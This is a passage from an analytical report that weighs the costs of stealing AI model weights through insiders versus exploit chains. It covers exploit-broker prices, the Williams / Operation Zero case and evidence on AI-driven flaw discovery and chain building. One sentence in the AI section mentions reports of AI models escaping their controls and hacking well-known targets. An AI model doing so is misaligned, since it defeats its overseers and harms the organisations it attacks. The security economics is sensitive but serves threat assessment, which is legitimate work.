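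American spending plans support the same conclusion. "Cyber weapons and tools" is one of six elements that the Congressional Research Service lists in the system Cyber Command is building for its forces. The others are sensors, infrastructure, a data platform, a training environment, and command and control. MeriTalk reported that Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that she expected the biggest gains from deeper skills and "more time on keyboard" rather than a larger force.

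Smeets's argument complicates RAND's point about marginal cost. An exploit can be reused on other targets, but an operator who spends six months in one company's network can't spend those months in another's. If skilled people are the scarce resource, the cost of attacking a laboratory includes the other work those people would have done. According to RAND's 2024 study, even the most advanced states carry out their most highly resourced operations infrequently, which is hard to explain if an additional operation costs almost nothing.

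The marginal cost is therefore low for a state with spare operators and higher for one whose best teams are busy supporting a war or hacking a rival's government. How much a government wants the weights then matters more than the price of any tool.

### Buying a complete service

Many states have no hacking programme, but they can buy spyware as a service. The company supplies the exploits, software and support, and replaces exploits when a vendor patches them. The customer pays a share of the company's fixed costs instead of building its own team. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists the following prices.

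| Service | Customer or offer | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team | Sudan's intelligence service, 2012 | €960,000 | Leaked contract records |
| FinFisher | Full toolset | €1.4 million | Price list leaked in 2014 |
| Pegasus (NSO Group) | Ghana's communications regulator, 2015, through a reseller | $8 million | Press report |
| Pegasus | Mexico's attorney general's office, 2014 | $32 million | Press report of Mexican disclosures |
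| Predator (Intellexa) | Commercial proposal, 2022 | €13.6 million | Leaked document |
| Candiru | Project proposal | €16 million | Document leaked in 2021 |

The last two prices in the table are offers, and the table doesn't show that anyone paid them. The Ghanaian price includes a large margin for the reseller, since NSO Group charged the reseller $5.5 million. Mexico's government put its total spending on Pegasus at $61 million, across 31 contracts.

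A leaked Pegasus price list from 2016 shows the same economics as a state programme, on a smaller scale. A customer paid $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to monitor ten iPhones or Android phones, which comes to $115,000 a phone. Monitoring a hundred more phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each, which brought the average for all 110 down to about $17,700.

These services are of limited use for stealing weights because they infect individual people's phones and, in some cases, computers, whereas a laboratory keeps its weights on servers. A customer might read a researcher's messages, or even capture a password, but would still need people who could get from that device to the weights. It would have to hire or train the hackers that the service was supposed to replace. A contract worth a few million dollars buys a state a good deal of surveillance but only a small part of what it needs to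 steal the weights remotely.

### Recruiters are a standing investment too

So far, counting only marginal costs has favoured hacking. But intelligence services already employ trained recruiters, maintain their cover and employ people to assess potential sources. Richard Aldrich's guess that three or four agents a decade justify a service's wage bill implies a large fixed cost that approaching one more potential source doesn't increase. If analysts leave out the cost of a state's existing hackers and exploits, they should also leave out the cost of its recruiters.

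The objection is right, but its effect in the invented example is small. Removing the employee route's $100,000 share of fixed costs lowers its cost per success from $4.5 million to $4 million, while the chain's fell from $3.5 million to $750,000. The chain's cost fell further because most of it was a reusable purchase, whereas most of the employee route's cost came from the risk of exposure and the high chance of failure. A service can't reuse an accepted bribe at another laboratory, and an officer cultivating one person has less time for the next.

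The comparison changes if a state already has a source inside the laboratory. An employee recruited years ago is like an exploit in stock, because asking them for one more thing costs little. If the request costs $50,000 and the expected loss from exposure is still $600,000, the source would have to succeed 87 percent of the time to match the state's $750,000 hack. If the expected loss were half as large, 47 percent would be enough. But laboratories are young companies, and a service that became interested in them recently may have had little time to place anyone.

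States also don't have to choose between exploits and a recruit. Stuxnet was one of the most elaborate cyber operations on record, but its zero-days weren't enough on their own because the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz wasn't connected to the internet, so somebody had to get the malware inside. In 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in Yahoo News that the Dutch intelligence service had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. According to their anonymous sources, he first supplied information about the plant that the developers needed and later helped to get the malware inside, probably on a USB drive. In 2024 Modderkolk reported in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that the infiltrator was instead a Dutch engineer who had worked at the site. No government has confirmed either account, but in both the operation needed a human infiltrator.

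Adding a person makes sense when the exploits alone would probably fail. In the invented example, a state's chain costs $300,000 per attempt. If it had only a 5 percent chance against an isolated network, each success would cost $6 million. If recruiting an employee cost a further $800,000, including the risk of exposure, and raised the chance to 40 percent, each success would cost $2.75 million. Against a poorly isolated network, where the chain alone already works 40 percent of the time, each success costs $750,000, so adding the employee would raise the cost per success even if it guaranteed that the attack worked.

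An insider can also supply the exploits for a remote attack. Peter Williams, a former general manager at Trenchant, the exploit-making arm of the American defence contractor L3Harris, stole eight zero-day exploits from his employer and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, which cites the US Justice Department, says that he received $1.3 million and was sentenced to 87 months in prison. Trenchant had its own researchers and security, but one employee was able to take the exploits.

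## What zero-day exploits sell for

The price lists that exploit brokers publish show what they offer sellers. Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, advertises what it will pay researchers but keeps the price it charges customers private, so an attacker can't use the list to find out what an exploit would cost to buy. There is much less evidence of actual payments, and it comes mostly from leaks, press reports and one criminal case.

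### What brokers advertise

TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compiles the lists that were public in early 2026. TrendAI is the enterprise arm of the security company Trend Micro, and its Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to manufacturers for patching.

In the price lists, a full chain contains all the exploits needed to take over a device. A zero-click chain works without the owner doing anything, while a one-click chain needs the owner to open something, such as a link. Privilege escalation turns limited access to a machine into administrator rights. A hypervisor lets one physical server run several isolated virtual machines, and a hypervisor escape breaks out of that isolation.

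| Broker and date | Exploit | List price |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdfense, early 2026 | iPhone, zero-click full chain | $5 million to $7 million |
| | Android, zero-click full chain | $5 million |
| | Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million |
| | Hypervisor escape (VMware ESXi or Hyper-V) | $500,000 |
| | Web server software (Apache or Microsoft IIS) | $500,000 |
| | Microsoft Exchange or SharePoint | $250,000 |
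| | Linux or Windows privilege escalation | $100,000 |
| | Firewall and VPN appliances (Cisco, Fortinet, Citrix and others) | About $100,000 |
| Operation Zero, September 2023 | Phone exploits, Android and iPhone | Up to $20 million |
| Operation Zero, August 2025 | Phone chain | $2.5 million |
| Zerodium, last known list | Android, zero-click full chain | $2.5 million |
| | iPhone, zero-click full chain | $2 million |
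| | Chrome, full chain | $500,000 |

SecurityWeek reported Operation Zero's $20 million offer. The lower figure comes from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, which attributes it to the broker's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and treats the $20 million offer as marketing. Before 2023, Operation Zero had never offered more than $200,000.

In 2015, Zerodium became the first company to publish a full price chart. TrendAI lists Zerodium's prices as "historical reference", and the highest date from 2019. It is unclear whether Zerodium still buys exploits, so its list is useful only as a record of the market at that time.

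Brokers can't pay their top prices often. Crowdfense's programme has a budget of $30 million, which would buy four to six iPhone chains. Zerodium reportedly spent $1 million to $3 million a month in 2019, when one top chain would have cost it $2 million or more. Top prices also come with conditions. The prices in a chart that *Forbes* published in 2012 were for exploits that worked on the newest version of the software, were offered to only one buyer and were unknown to the manufacturer.

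### Why phone prices say little about breaking into a company

The multimillion-dollar prices are for exploit chains that can take over one person's phone without the owner noticing. Police forces and intelligence services want them because a phone holds messages, contacts and a record of the owner's movements. Prices are high because many governments want these chains and few researchers can supply one that defeats a modern phone.

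An attacker has much more choice when targeting a company's network, because it contains products from dozens of manufacturers and a flaw in any one of them may be enough to get in. Crowdfense's list prices for a firewall exploit, a Linux privilege escalation and a hypervisor escape add up to $700,000, about a seventh of the lowest price for an iPhone chain. Whether those three would get an attacker to the weights depends on how the laboratory has built its network.

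Pricing the exploits as phone exploits can make the recruited employee cheaper than the hack. In the invented example, the attacker spent $800,000 on exploits and the hack cost $3.5 million per success, against $4.5 million for the employee. If the exploits cost $5 million and nothing else changed, the hack would cost $14 million per success. At $700,000, it would cost $3.25 million and still be cheaper than the employee.

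TrendAI argues that exploits for edge devices are underpriced for the access they give. Edge devices are the firewalls, VPN gateways and routers between a company's internal network and the internet. Its example is Ivanti Connect Secure, a VPN product with around 33,000 installations, mostly in companies and governments. The product connects directly to an organisation's directory of user accounts, so an attacker who controls one device gets immediate access to the network. One exploit may also work against hundreds of organisations.

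TrendAI compares Crowdfense's price list with the prizes at Pwn2Own, a Zero Day Initiative contest in which researchers attack fully patched products and the manufacturers then fix the flaws. Crowdfense offers about 20 to 40 times the prize for a phone chain, but TrendAI puts the ratio at only two to five for a home or small-office router. TrendAI concludes that buyers of secret exploits pay too little for those that target edge devices, which makes these exploits attractive to states that want something "affordable enough to burn".

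The figures don't fully support this argument. Prizes for individual routers ranged from $3,000 to $25,000, and Crowdfense offers $50,000, which is two to nearly 17 times as much. The comparison also excludes the Cisco and Fortinet firewalls that a laboratory might use, because Pwn2Own had no category for them. Contest prizes for hypervisor escapes were $150,000 to $250,000, a third to a half of Crowdfense's price, so a modest premium isn't unique to edge devices.

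A low price may also reflect plentiful supply, in which case the exploits are not mispriced. If researchers find flaws in firewalls fairly easily, competition between them will keep the price down however valuable the access is to the buyer. Either way, a way into the network costs an attacker about $100,000 at list price.

Attackers can sometimes use an n-day, a flaw that is already publicly known, instead of a zero-day. Ivanti patched a serious flaw in Connect Secure on 11 February 2025, and about a month later a group that researchers call UNC5221 began exploiting it on devices whose owners had not installed the patch.

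### What buyers have paid

The table below lists the best-known payments for exploits. Except for the Williams sale, the figures come from the documents and reporting that *Confirmed Historical Prices* draws on.

| Date | Buyer and seller | Exploit | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A US agency, from the researcher Charlie Miller | Linux | $50,000 | Miller's own paper |
| 2012 | A US government contractor, through a broker known as the Grugq | iPhone | $250,000 | *Forbes* |
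| 2013 | Hacking Team, from Vitaliy Toropov | Adobe Flash | $45,000 | Leaked emails |
| 2014 | Hacking Team, from Toropov | Adobe Flash | $40,000 | Leaked emails |
| 2014 | Hacking Team, from Vulnerabilities Brokerage International | Windows privilege escalation | $95,000 | Leaked emails |
| 2014–15 | Hacking Team, from Netragard | Adobe Reader | $80,500 | Leaked emails |
| 2015 | Hacking Team, from Toropov | Adobe Flash | $39,000 | Leaked emails |
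| 2016 | The FBI, from Azimuth Security | Unlocking an iPhone 5C | $900,000 | *Washington Post* |
| 2022–25 | Operation Zero, from Peter Williams | Eight exploits or components | $1.3 million in total | US government statements |

Miller's sale shows how much offers for the same exploit can vary. One agency offered him $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, then agreed to $50,000 without that condition.

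Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, bought exploits to get its software onto targets' devices. A hacker broke into the company in 2015 and published its emails, which the researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich used to reconstruct what it had paid. Its suppliers lowered their asking prices from $100,000 to $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit and from $150,000 to $95,000 for a Windows exploit.

*Confirmed Historical Prices* says that brokers have paid 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximum prices, citing a 2022 paper by Dellago, Simpson and Woods. Hacking Team's purchases only partly fit that range when compared with Zerodium's first price list, from November 2015. Hacking Team paid about half of Zerodium's listed $80,000 for each Flash exploit, almost exactly the listed $80,000 for the Reader exploit, and nearly twice the listed $50,000 for privilege escalation.

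The reason may be that Hacking Team bought the Windows exploit from a broker that needed its own margin, whereas Zerodium's list was for researchers selling to a broker. An attacker with money but no researchers is in Hacking Team's position, so halving a list price could badly underestimate what that attacker would pay. The sample is tiny, though, and the products were not identical.

The $900,000 was for access to the phone of one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. The FBI already had the phone and needed to get past its passcode, so the exploit did not have to reach it over the internet. The price therefore reflects how badly the FBI wanted one phone opened more than what exploits for corporate networks sell for. No official document has confirmed the sum. The seller, Azimuth Security, later became part of Trenchant, the company from which Williams stole.

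### Exclusivity, instalments and commission

An exploit's price can depend on whether the sale is exclusive, meaning the seller promises not to sell the exploit to anyone else. Every use risks exposing the exploit, so a buyer who wants it to keep working has reason to pay more for that promise. In 2024 an advert on a criminal forum offered an exploit for a Fortinet VPN for half a bitcoin (about $30,000 at the time), or one bitcoin (about $60,000) for exclusive rights. Those were asking prices, and there is no evidence that anyone paid them.

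Hacking Team bought Toropov's Flash exploits on a non-exclusive basis, which helps explain why they cost less than the Reader exploit. Some vendors sold subscriptions. In 2011 the American company Endgame offered a package of 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million, or $100,000 each. A subscriber shares the exploits with an unknown number of other customers, which is risky for an attacker who plans to spend months inside one laboratory.

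Buyers also tend to pay in instalments. Toropov received $22,500 of the $45,000 for his 2013 exploit at the start and $11,250 in each of the next two months. If the exploit stopped working early, the buyer could withhold the remaining payments.

Paying in instalments gives the buyer little protection against ordinary bad luck, since an exploit has only about a 2 to 4 percent chance of dying within two months at the rates in RAND's 2017 data. The instalments probably matter more as a check on the seller, who might have exaggerated what the exploit does or sell it to someone else who uses it carelessly. They also mean that the seller can receive much less than the contract's headline figure.

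A broker who arranges a sale takes a commission. Maor Shwartz, a former broker, said in 2019 that he charged 17 percent when selling for companies and 15 percent when selling to governments, and the Grugq took about 15 percent. A 15 percent commission on the $250,000 iPhone exploit in the table left about $212,500 for the developer. A company such as Operation Zero instead buys exploits itself and resells them, so its profit depends on how many customers it can find for each one.

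### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

The most detailed public account of exploit contracts comes from the prosecution of Peter Williams, a manager at Trenchant, which sells hacking tools to the United States and its closest allies. Williams had worked for his country's electronic spying agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, before joining a firm that became part of Trenchant. He sold eight of his employer's exploits to Operation Zero, a broker that claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*).

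Trenchant kept its code on a network not connected to the internet, but Williams had legitimate access to it. In April 2022 he approached Operation Zero under a false name and signed a contract for about $240,000. Kim Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, published in Zero Day, sets out the terms from court records. Operation Zero generally paid a first sum after confirming that the code worked, and more if it kept working. In one case Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

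The largest known contract, signed in December 2023, promised $2 million. Prosecutors noted that the sum was consistent with a bounty the broker had advertised that September. In June 2025 Williams signed another contract, for $500,000, with $300,000 paid at the start and two later payments of $100,000 each.

By then the FBI was investigating. Trenchant had learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its software, and assigned Williams to oversee the internal inquiry. The company fired one of his subordinates, who says he did nothing wrong. Williams met FBI agents days after signing the June contract and confessed in August when they confronted him with the evidence.

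The Department of Justice (2025) charged him with stealing trade secrets for a buyer in Russia, and he pleaded guilty to two counts on 29 October 2025. In February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia) states that his contracts were worth up to $4 million and that he received $1.3 million. The court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million and pay the same amount in restitution. Zero Day reported that the court added another $10 million in restitution in May 2026.

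On the day of the sentence, the US government imposed sanctions on the buyer. *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, names four people and three companies, including Zelenyuk and Operation Zero. The sanctions freeze their property within US jurisdiction and prohibit Americans from dealing with them. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes the office's finding that the broker had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user".

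The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) adds that Zelenyuk set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to get around existing sanctions on Russian banks. Operation Zero can presumably still trade with customers who don't need American banks, so the sanctions make its business harder but may not end it.

### Is a thief's price a market price?

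The case produced four very different sums for the same eight tools.

| Sum | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Received by Williams | $1.3 million | Payments for the exploits he delivered |
| Promised in his contracts | Up to $4 million | First payments plus later ones, if the exploits kept working |
| Restitution | $11.3 million | What the court ordered him to pay |
| Loss stated by prosecutors | $35 million | Harm to his employer |

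The $1.3 million works out at $162,500 per exploit. *Confirmed Historical Prices* compares this with the $20 million offer and argues that the advertised maximum was 124 times the price actually paid. The comparison is unfair because the $20 million was for taking over a phone, and the court records don't reveal what kinds of exploit Williams sold. Some were components, which may have been only parts of a working tool. In the one contract known to match an advertised bounty, the buyer promised the full advertised price.

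He apparently didn't collect most of it, however. He received the $300,000 first payment on the June 2025 contract, so if $1.3 million was his total, no more than $1 million came from the other seven contracts combined, including the one for $2 million. Zetter cautions that the court documents describe the $1.3 million only as first payments, so he may have received more.

A thief has several reasons to accept a low price. He has paid nothing to develop the exploit, can't offer it openly to competing buyers and can't sue if the buyer stops paying. The tools Williams sold may also not have been the most valuable ones. His lawyer said he chose those he thought least likely to do harm, although prosecutors called them "incredibly powerful". His defence also described money troubles and depression, although he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same period.

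Operation Zero may not have known that its supplier was a thief. Zetter found it unclear whether the company knew who he was, and if it didn't, it had no special reason to offer him less than any other unknown seller. It did have reason to worry about exclusivity, because Trenchant still owned the same code and could keep selling it to allied governments, any of which might expose a flaw by using it. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians.

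The $35 million is an even worse guide to the price of an exploit. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* puts the employer's loss at more than $35 million, but Zetter traced the figure to an FBI interview in which Williams estimated the value of just two of the tools. A developer can sell one tool to several governments, so losing it may cost the developer far more than any single customer would have paid.

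The $162,500 average is therefore better treated as a low estimate for exploits of this quality, and the $500,000 average promised in the contracts is closer to what an ordinary seller could expect if the exploits kept working. Nobody has published what Operation Zero's customers paid. If the broker had sold each tool to one customer and kept 15 percent of the price, that customer would have paid about $191,000 on the lower average or $588,000 on the higher one. If several customers had bought the same tool, the broker could have charged each of them less and still made more.

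## Whether AI has made exploit chains cheap

The newest exploit sale on public record dates from 2025, and AI models have since become much better at finding flaws and writing exploits. Quantro Security's *The $3 Exploit* (2026), a press release for the company's own study, claimed that AI had made exploitation cheap enough to "collapse the economic barrier" that used to protect most companies. An attacker who wants model weights has to find flaws, turn them into reliable exploits, join the exploits into a chain and then run an intrusion without alerting the laboratory. There is strong evidence that the cost of finding flaws has collapsed, but little evidence that the cost of running an undetected intrusion has.

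### Finding a flaw

Researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security found more than 300 critical zero-days in 72 hours in plugins for WordPress, a popular website system. Their AI agents read each plugin's code and tested the suspected flaws on a running copy. The AI charges averaged about $20 per flaw, according to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*.

The $20 excludes the researcher's time, which was 30 to 60 minutes to check each finding. At RAND's 2017 figure of $210,000 a year for an exploit developer, or about $100 an hour, the checking cost $50 to $100 per flaw, several times as much as the AI. Steven Yu of TrendAI called human review the main bottleneck.

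Yu also warned that the cost depends heavily on how secure the code is. Volunteers with no security budget maintain many of the million or more WordPress plugins, and a laboratory is unlikely to rely on such a plugin to protect its weights.

V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, is a much harder target. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports a test of whether seven publicly available AI models could find a critical V8 flaw that was not in their training data. Eight months earlier, the best model had run for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

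Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, and it already knew that this flaw existed. An attacker doesn't know this in advance, and has to pay for false alarms and for searches that find nothing. The $4.24 also covers only finding one bug, not writing an exploit for it.

The cost of finding flaws varies widely even within one piece of software. The newsletter AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* reports that the startup depthfirst spent about $1,000 to find 21 flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, or about $48 each. Anthropic's Mythos model found a 16-year-old flaw in the same code for roughly ten times the $1,000 total.

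Cheap discovery alone can't make exploits nearly free. Even if the search cost nothing, the 22 days of exploit writing in RAND's minimum estimate would still cost about $12,700.

### Writing an exploit that works

AI has also made some exploits cheap to write. In Quantro's study, agents produced working exploits for 2,183 of 3,029 flaws, or 72 percent, at a median of $2.83 and 11 minutes each. All of the flaws were already public, so the agents started from a published description. They also only had to produce a proof of concept, which is code that shows the flaw can be exploited. An intruder needs code that works almost every time on a defended machine, because a crash may alert the owner.

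Browser exploits give a better idea of the harder work. In *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, Pedhapati reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra wrote an exploit for a recent version of Chrome with "limited nudges". He called this a huge jump from Claude Opus 4.6, which he had tested three months earlier. The exploit took over only the renderer, the isolated part of the browser that handles web pages, so an attacker would still have needed a way to escape it. Pedhapati's company, Hacktron, works with OpenAI to find flaws in OpenAI's systems.

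Criminals seem to get less from AI than these researchers do. In June 2026 the Russian security company BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models, which their makers adapt to write malicious code. The Russian technology news site CNews reports in *Теневой ИИ* (2026) that none produced a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts had the right structure, but key parts didn't work. BI.ZONE thought such models would speed up an experienced attacker's routine work but wouldn't give a beginner the missing skills.

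Positive Technologies, another Russian security company, found sellers passing off ordinary language models to novices as hacking tools, according to CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026).

### Building a chain

The strongest evidence that chains are cheaper comes from the security company XBOW. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how XBOW used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to build a three-flaw Chrome chain in six days in August. The chain ran code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a web page. XBOW put the AI charges at about $40,000, and Google paid its top reward of $250,000.

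Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the XBOW researcher who built the chain with the agents, estimated that a team of four used to need six to nine months. At RAND's assumed salary, that labour would cost $420,000 to $630,000. The new chain took six days of one researcher's time, which adds about $3,500 to XBOW's AI charges, so it cost about a tenth as much, or less.

That is a marginal cost. XBOW took on the challenge in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. The researchers also chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to combine. A group without that experience and preparation couldn't expect to match the six days.

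Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a less dramatic result, a chain of five Chrome flaws that three people built part-time in about three months with help from several AI models. The researcher who found the flaws had almost no background in browsers. Calif estimated that leading firms used to need six months to a year of nearly full-time work to build such a chain. The team had a working demonstration in early May but spent a couple more weeks, on and off, making it reliable. The chain ended in a part of Chrome that still has restricted permissions, so it did not get as far as XBOW's.

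Google's changes to its bug bounties fit these results. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google cut the base reward for a memory-safety flaw in Chrome to $500 and some Chrome rewards to a tenth of what they were. It kept the reward for a full chain at up to $250,000 and raised its top Android award from $1 million to $1.5 million. Google is paying less for what AI produces in bulk, but at least as much as before for complete, difficult attacks. These rewards are company policy, so they are only indirect evidence of what an attacker would pay.

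### Running the intrusion

There is little public evidence on the cost of the last stage. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 a meaningful step up in cybersecurity and rated it High, below the top level of its risk framework. That rating applies only to the GPT-5.6 family and doesn't predict how later models will rate.

BI.ZONE wrote in June that attackers still couldn't automate a whole attack. This may already be out of date. In August, *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) referred to prominent stories of AI models escaping their controls and hacking well-known targets.

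A working exploit doesn't guarantee a successful attack. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google had found the first zero-day exploit that criminals appeared to have built with AI. It bypassed the second login check in a web-based administration tool, and the group planned to use it on many victims. The group's mistakes in implementing the exploit probably interfered with that plan, and Google suggested that its discovery may also have stopped the attack.

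If AI made the exploits in the invented example free, the hack would cost $1.5 million per success, the same as for an intruder who needs no zero-days. A state that already owned its exploits would save much less, so cheap exploits mainly help attackers who don't already have them.

### What attackers exploited in 2026

If zero-day chains had become cheap for everyone, attackers should be using many more zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. The first two rows below come from Help Net Security's summary of the findings, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), and the other two are calculated from them.

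| Flaws that attackers exploited | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 127 | 141 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| All flaws per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| N-days per month | 2.6 | 6.6 |

N-days account for about four of the seven extra flaws a month. Google's researchers also attributed most of the growth to n-days, and suggested that attackers may be using AI to quickly turn patches and public announcements into exploits. This agrees with Quantro's low-cost results on public flaws.

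August may account for most of the rise in zero-days. AI Central reports that Google counted 22 that month. An average of 11 over eight months makes about 88, so the other seven months averaged only about nine, barely more than in 2025. August could be a fluke or the start of a steeper rise. The counts also include only detected zero-days, so they might miss any used in a well-run theft of weights.

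Disclosures of new flaws doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The rise in discoveries has therefore led to a much smaller rise in attacks.

The flaws AI finds seem more useful to attackers than other flaws. Half of those that Google identified as probably AI-discovered allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run code on a distant machine, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google rated 58 percent of the probable AI discoveries medium risk, compared with 28 percent of the rest. It attributed much of the difference to researchers often pointing their agents at sensitive infrastructure. Google also thinks public records undercount AI's discoveries.

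Defenders' discoveries can also help attackers. An AI research agent built by Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more followed within seven days.

Researchers also disclosed 212 flaws in software that runs AI models in 2026. Nearly a quarter involve weaknesses that can let an outsider get past a firewall or extract saved copies of a model's weights. Google has confirmed attacks on only a handful of AI-related flaws, and a laboratory may not use the same software for its most valuable models. Still, one such flaw could replace several exploits in a chain for an attacker trying to steal weights.

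### What sellers charge

BI.ZONE said in August that exploit prices on criminal forums had held steady because well-known AI tools couldn't yet write a finished exploit, so attackers still had to pay specialists. According to CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026), an exploit for a known flaw in a web application costs $500 to $10,000, while prices for zero-days in corporate equipment start at $50,000 and can exceed $100,000.

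XBOW built its chain that same month, so BI.ZONE's explanation applies better to the tools criminals use than to the best models used by experts. A specialist who works faster with AI also has no reason to cut prices until competitors do. The forums cover a shrinking part of the trade, because police and platforms have blocked large forums and sellers have moved to private channels.

CNews' *Вышло исследование теневых ресурсов «Threat Zone 2026»* (2026) reports BI.ZONE's finding that average prices for access to companies rose by as much as 15 percent in a year, even though the number of adverts grew by 20 percent. Typical access to a corporate network costs $500 to $600, and administrator-level access costs $2,000 to $5,000 or more. A buyer targeting an ordinary company may therefore not need an exploit.

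A forum advert for a $17,000 iPhone exploit chain is better evidence of fraud than of cheap chains. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records the offer, which was made in April and included exclusive rights. The price was about 1/300 of the bottom of Crowdfense's range for a zero-click chain. Nobody has shown that the exploit existed, and a seller who really had it could presumably have asked a broker for far more.

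There is no public sign that any broker has cut its prices since TrendAI compiled their price lists in early 2026. This is only weak evidence that prices have held steady, because brokers rarely update their lists. Crowdfense's list dates from 2024, before the tools described here. Operation Zero may have had other priorities, since the United States sanctioned it in February.

### A shorter life for exploits

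An exploit that is cheap to make may also stop working sooner. Claudia d'Antoine, chief executive of the security firm Margin Research, calls a zero-day in software that AI models scan heavily a "half-day". The buyer has to assume that someone else's model will find it soon, and it may also turn up in a rival's stock. She expects popular software to be affected most, because AI companies train their models on it.

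She gives no measured lifetimes, and her company works in the market she describes, but two cases support her. One version of XBOW's chain nearly failed because Google already knew about a flaw it relied on. The team replaced the flaw with a spare it had ready. According to AI Central, two teams using different AI models found the same serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used for much of the web, within days of each other. The flaws were more than ten years old.

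BI.ZONE's data on forum adverts seem to point the other way. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that BI.ZONE could check 70 percent of the zero-day adverts posted from January to October against public records. By November, 77 percent of the adverts it could check had no matching public description, and almost half of the unmatched adverts were more than four months old.

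But an invented flaw will never get a public description. Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, points out that the researchers offer no independent confirmation of the sellers' claims. Four months is also short compared with the 6.9-year average in RAND's old data. The adverts therefore don't establish whether real exploits now have shorter lifespans.

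### Cheaper to build, more expensive to keep

In the guide *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) argues that a flaw has no intrinsic price and is worth only the payoff its owner can expect from it. He also notes that AI changes the timing for both attackers and defenders. Citing a warning from the exploit researcher Mark Dowd, Ellis calls an exploit its owner can't maintain "a depreciating asset on a timer".

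Suppose an attacker maintains a chain of four exploits and replaces each one when it stops working. The yearly upkeep is four times the cost of an exploit, divided by its average life in years. The first column below uses the invented example's $200,000 per exploit and RAND's average life. The other columns assume that AI cuts the cost by 80 percent but shortens the life.

| Invented figures | Before AI | Cheap, lasting one year | Cheap, lasting three months |
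|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per exploit | $200,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Average life | 6.9 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| Building the chain | $800,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Upkeep per year | $116,000 | $160,000 | $640,000 |
| **Total for one year** | **$916,000** | **$320,000** | **$800,000** |
| **Total for five years** | **$1,380,000** | **$960,000** | **$3,360,000** |

An attacker who needs the chain for a single operation gains in both AI cases, but one who wants permanent access gains only if the exploits last long enough. If they last three months, the chain that was cheaper at first costs more in total after about 15 months. Large states hold stocks of exploits for years, so they have more to lose from a shorter life than a group with one target.

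Shorter exploit lifetimes also make a slow intrusion riskier. The chance that all four exploits still work after six months is about 75 percent at RAND's rate and 14 percent if exploits last one year on average. An intruder may not need every exploit for that long, since some only get them through the first few layers, but would need spares for the others.

### What a lasting fall would look like

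The best evidence would be court records or leaked contracts showing that prices for complete chains against the same fully updated products fell over a year or more. The price alone could mislead, because access can cost more per month with a cheaper chain if it stops working sooner. An $800,000 chain that lasts 20 months costs $40,000 a month, while a $300,000 chain that lasts three months costs $100,000 a month.

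Prices could also fall because demand falls. A government that can build its own chains with AI has less reason to buy them, so a broker might lower its list prices even if chains were no easier to make. If prices fell because chains were cheaper to produce, sales or use should rise. Smaller groups would start using zero-days regularly, Google's monthly count would stay near August's level, and forum prices for zero-days would drop well below $50,000. Google might also cut its $250,000 reward for a Chrome chain, as it has already cut its rewards for single flaws.

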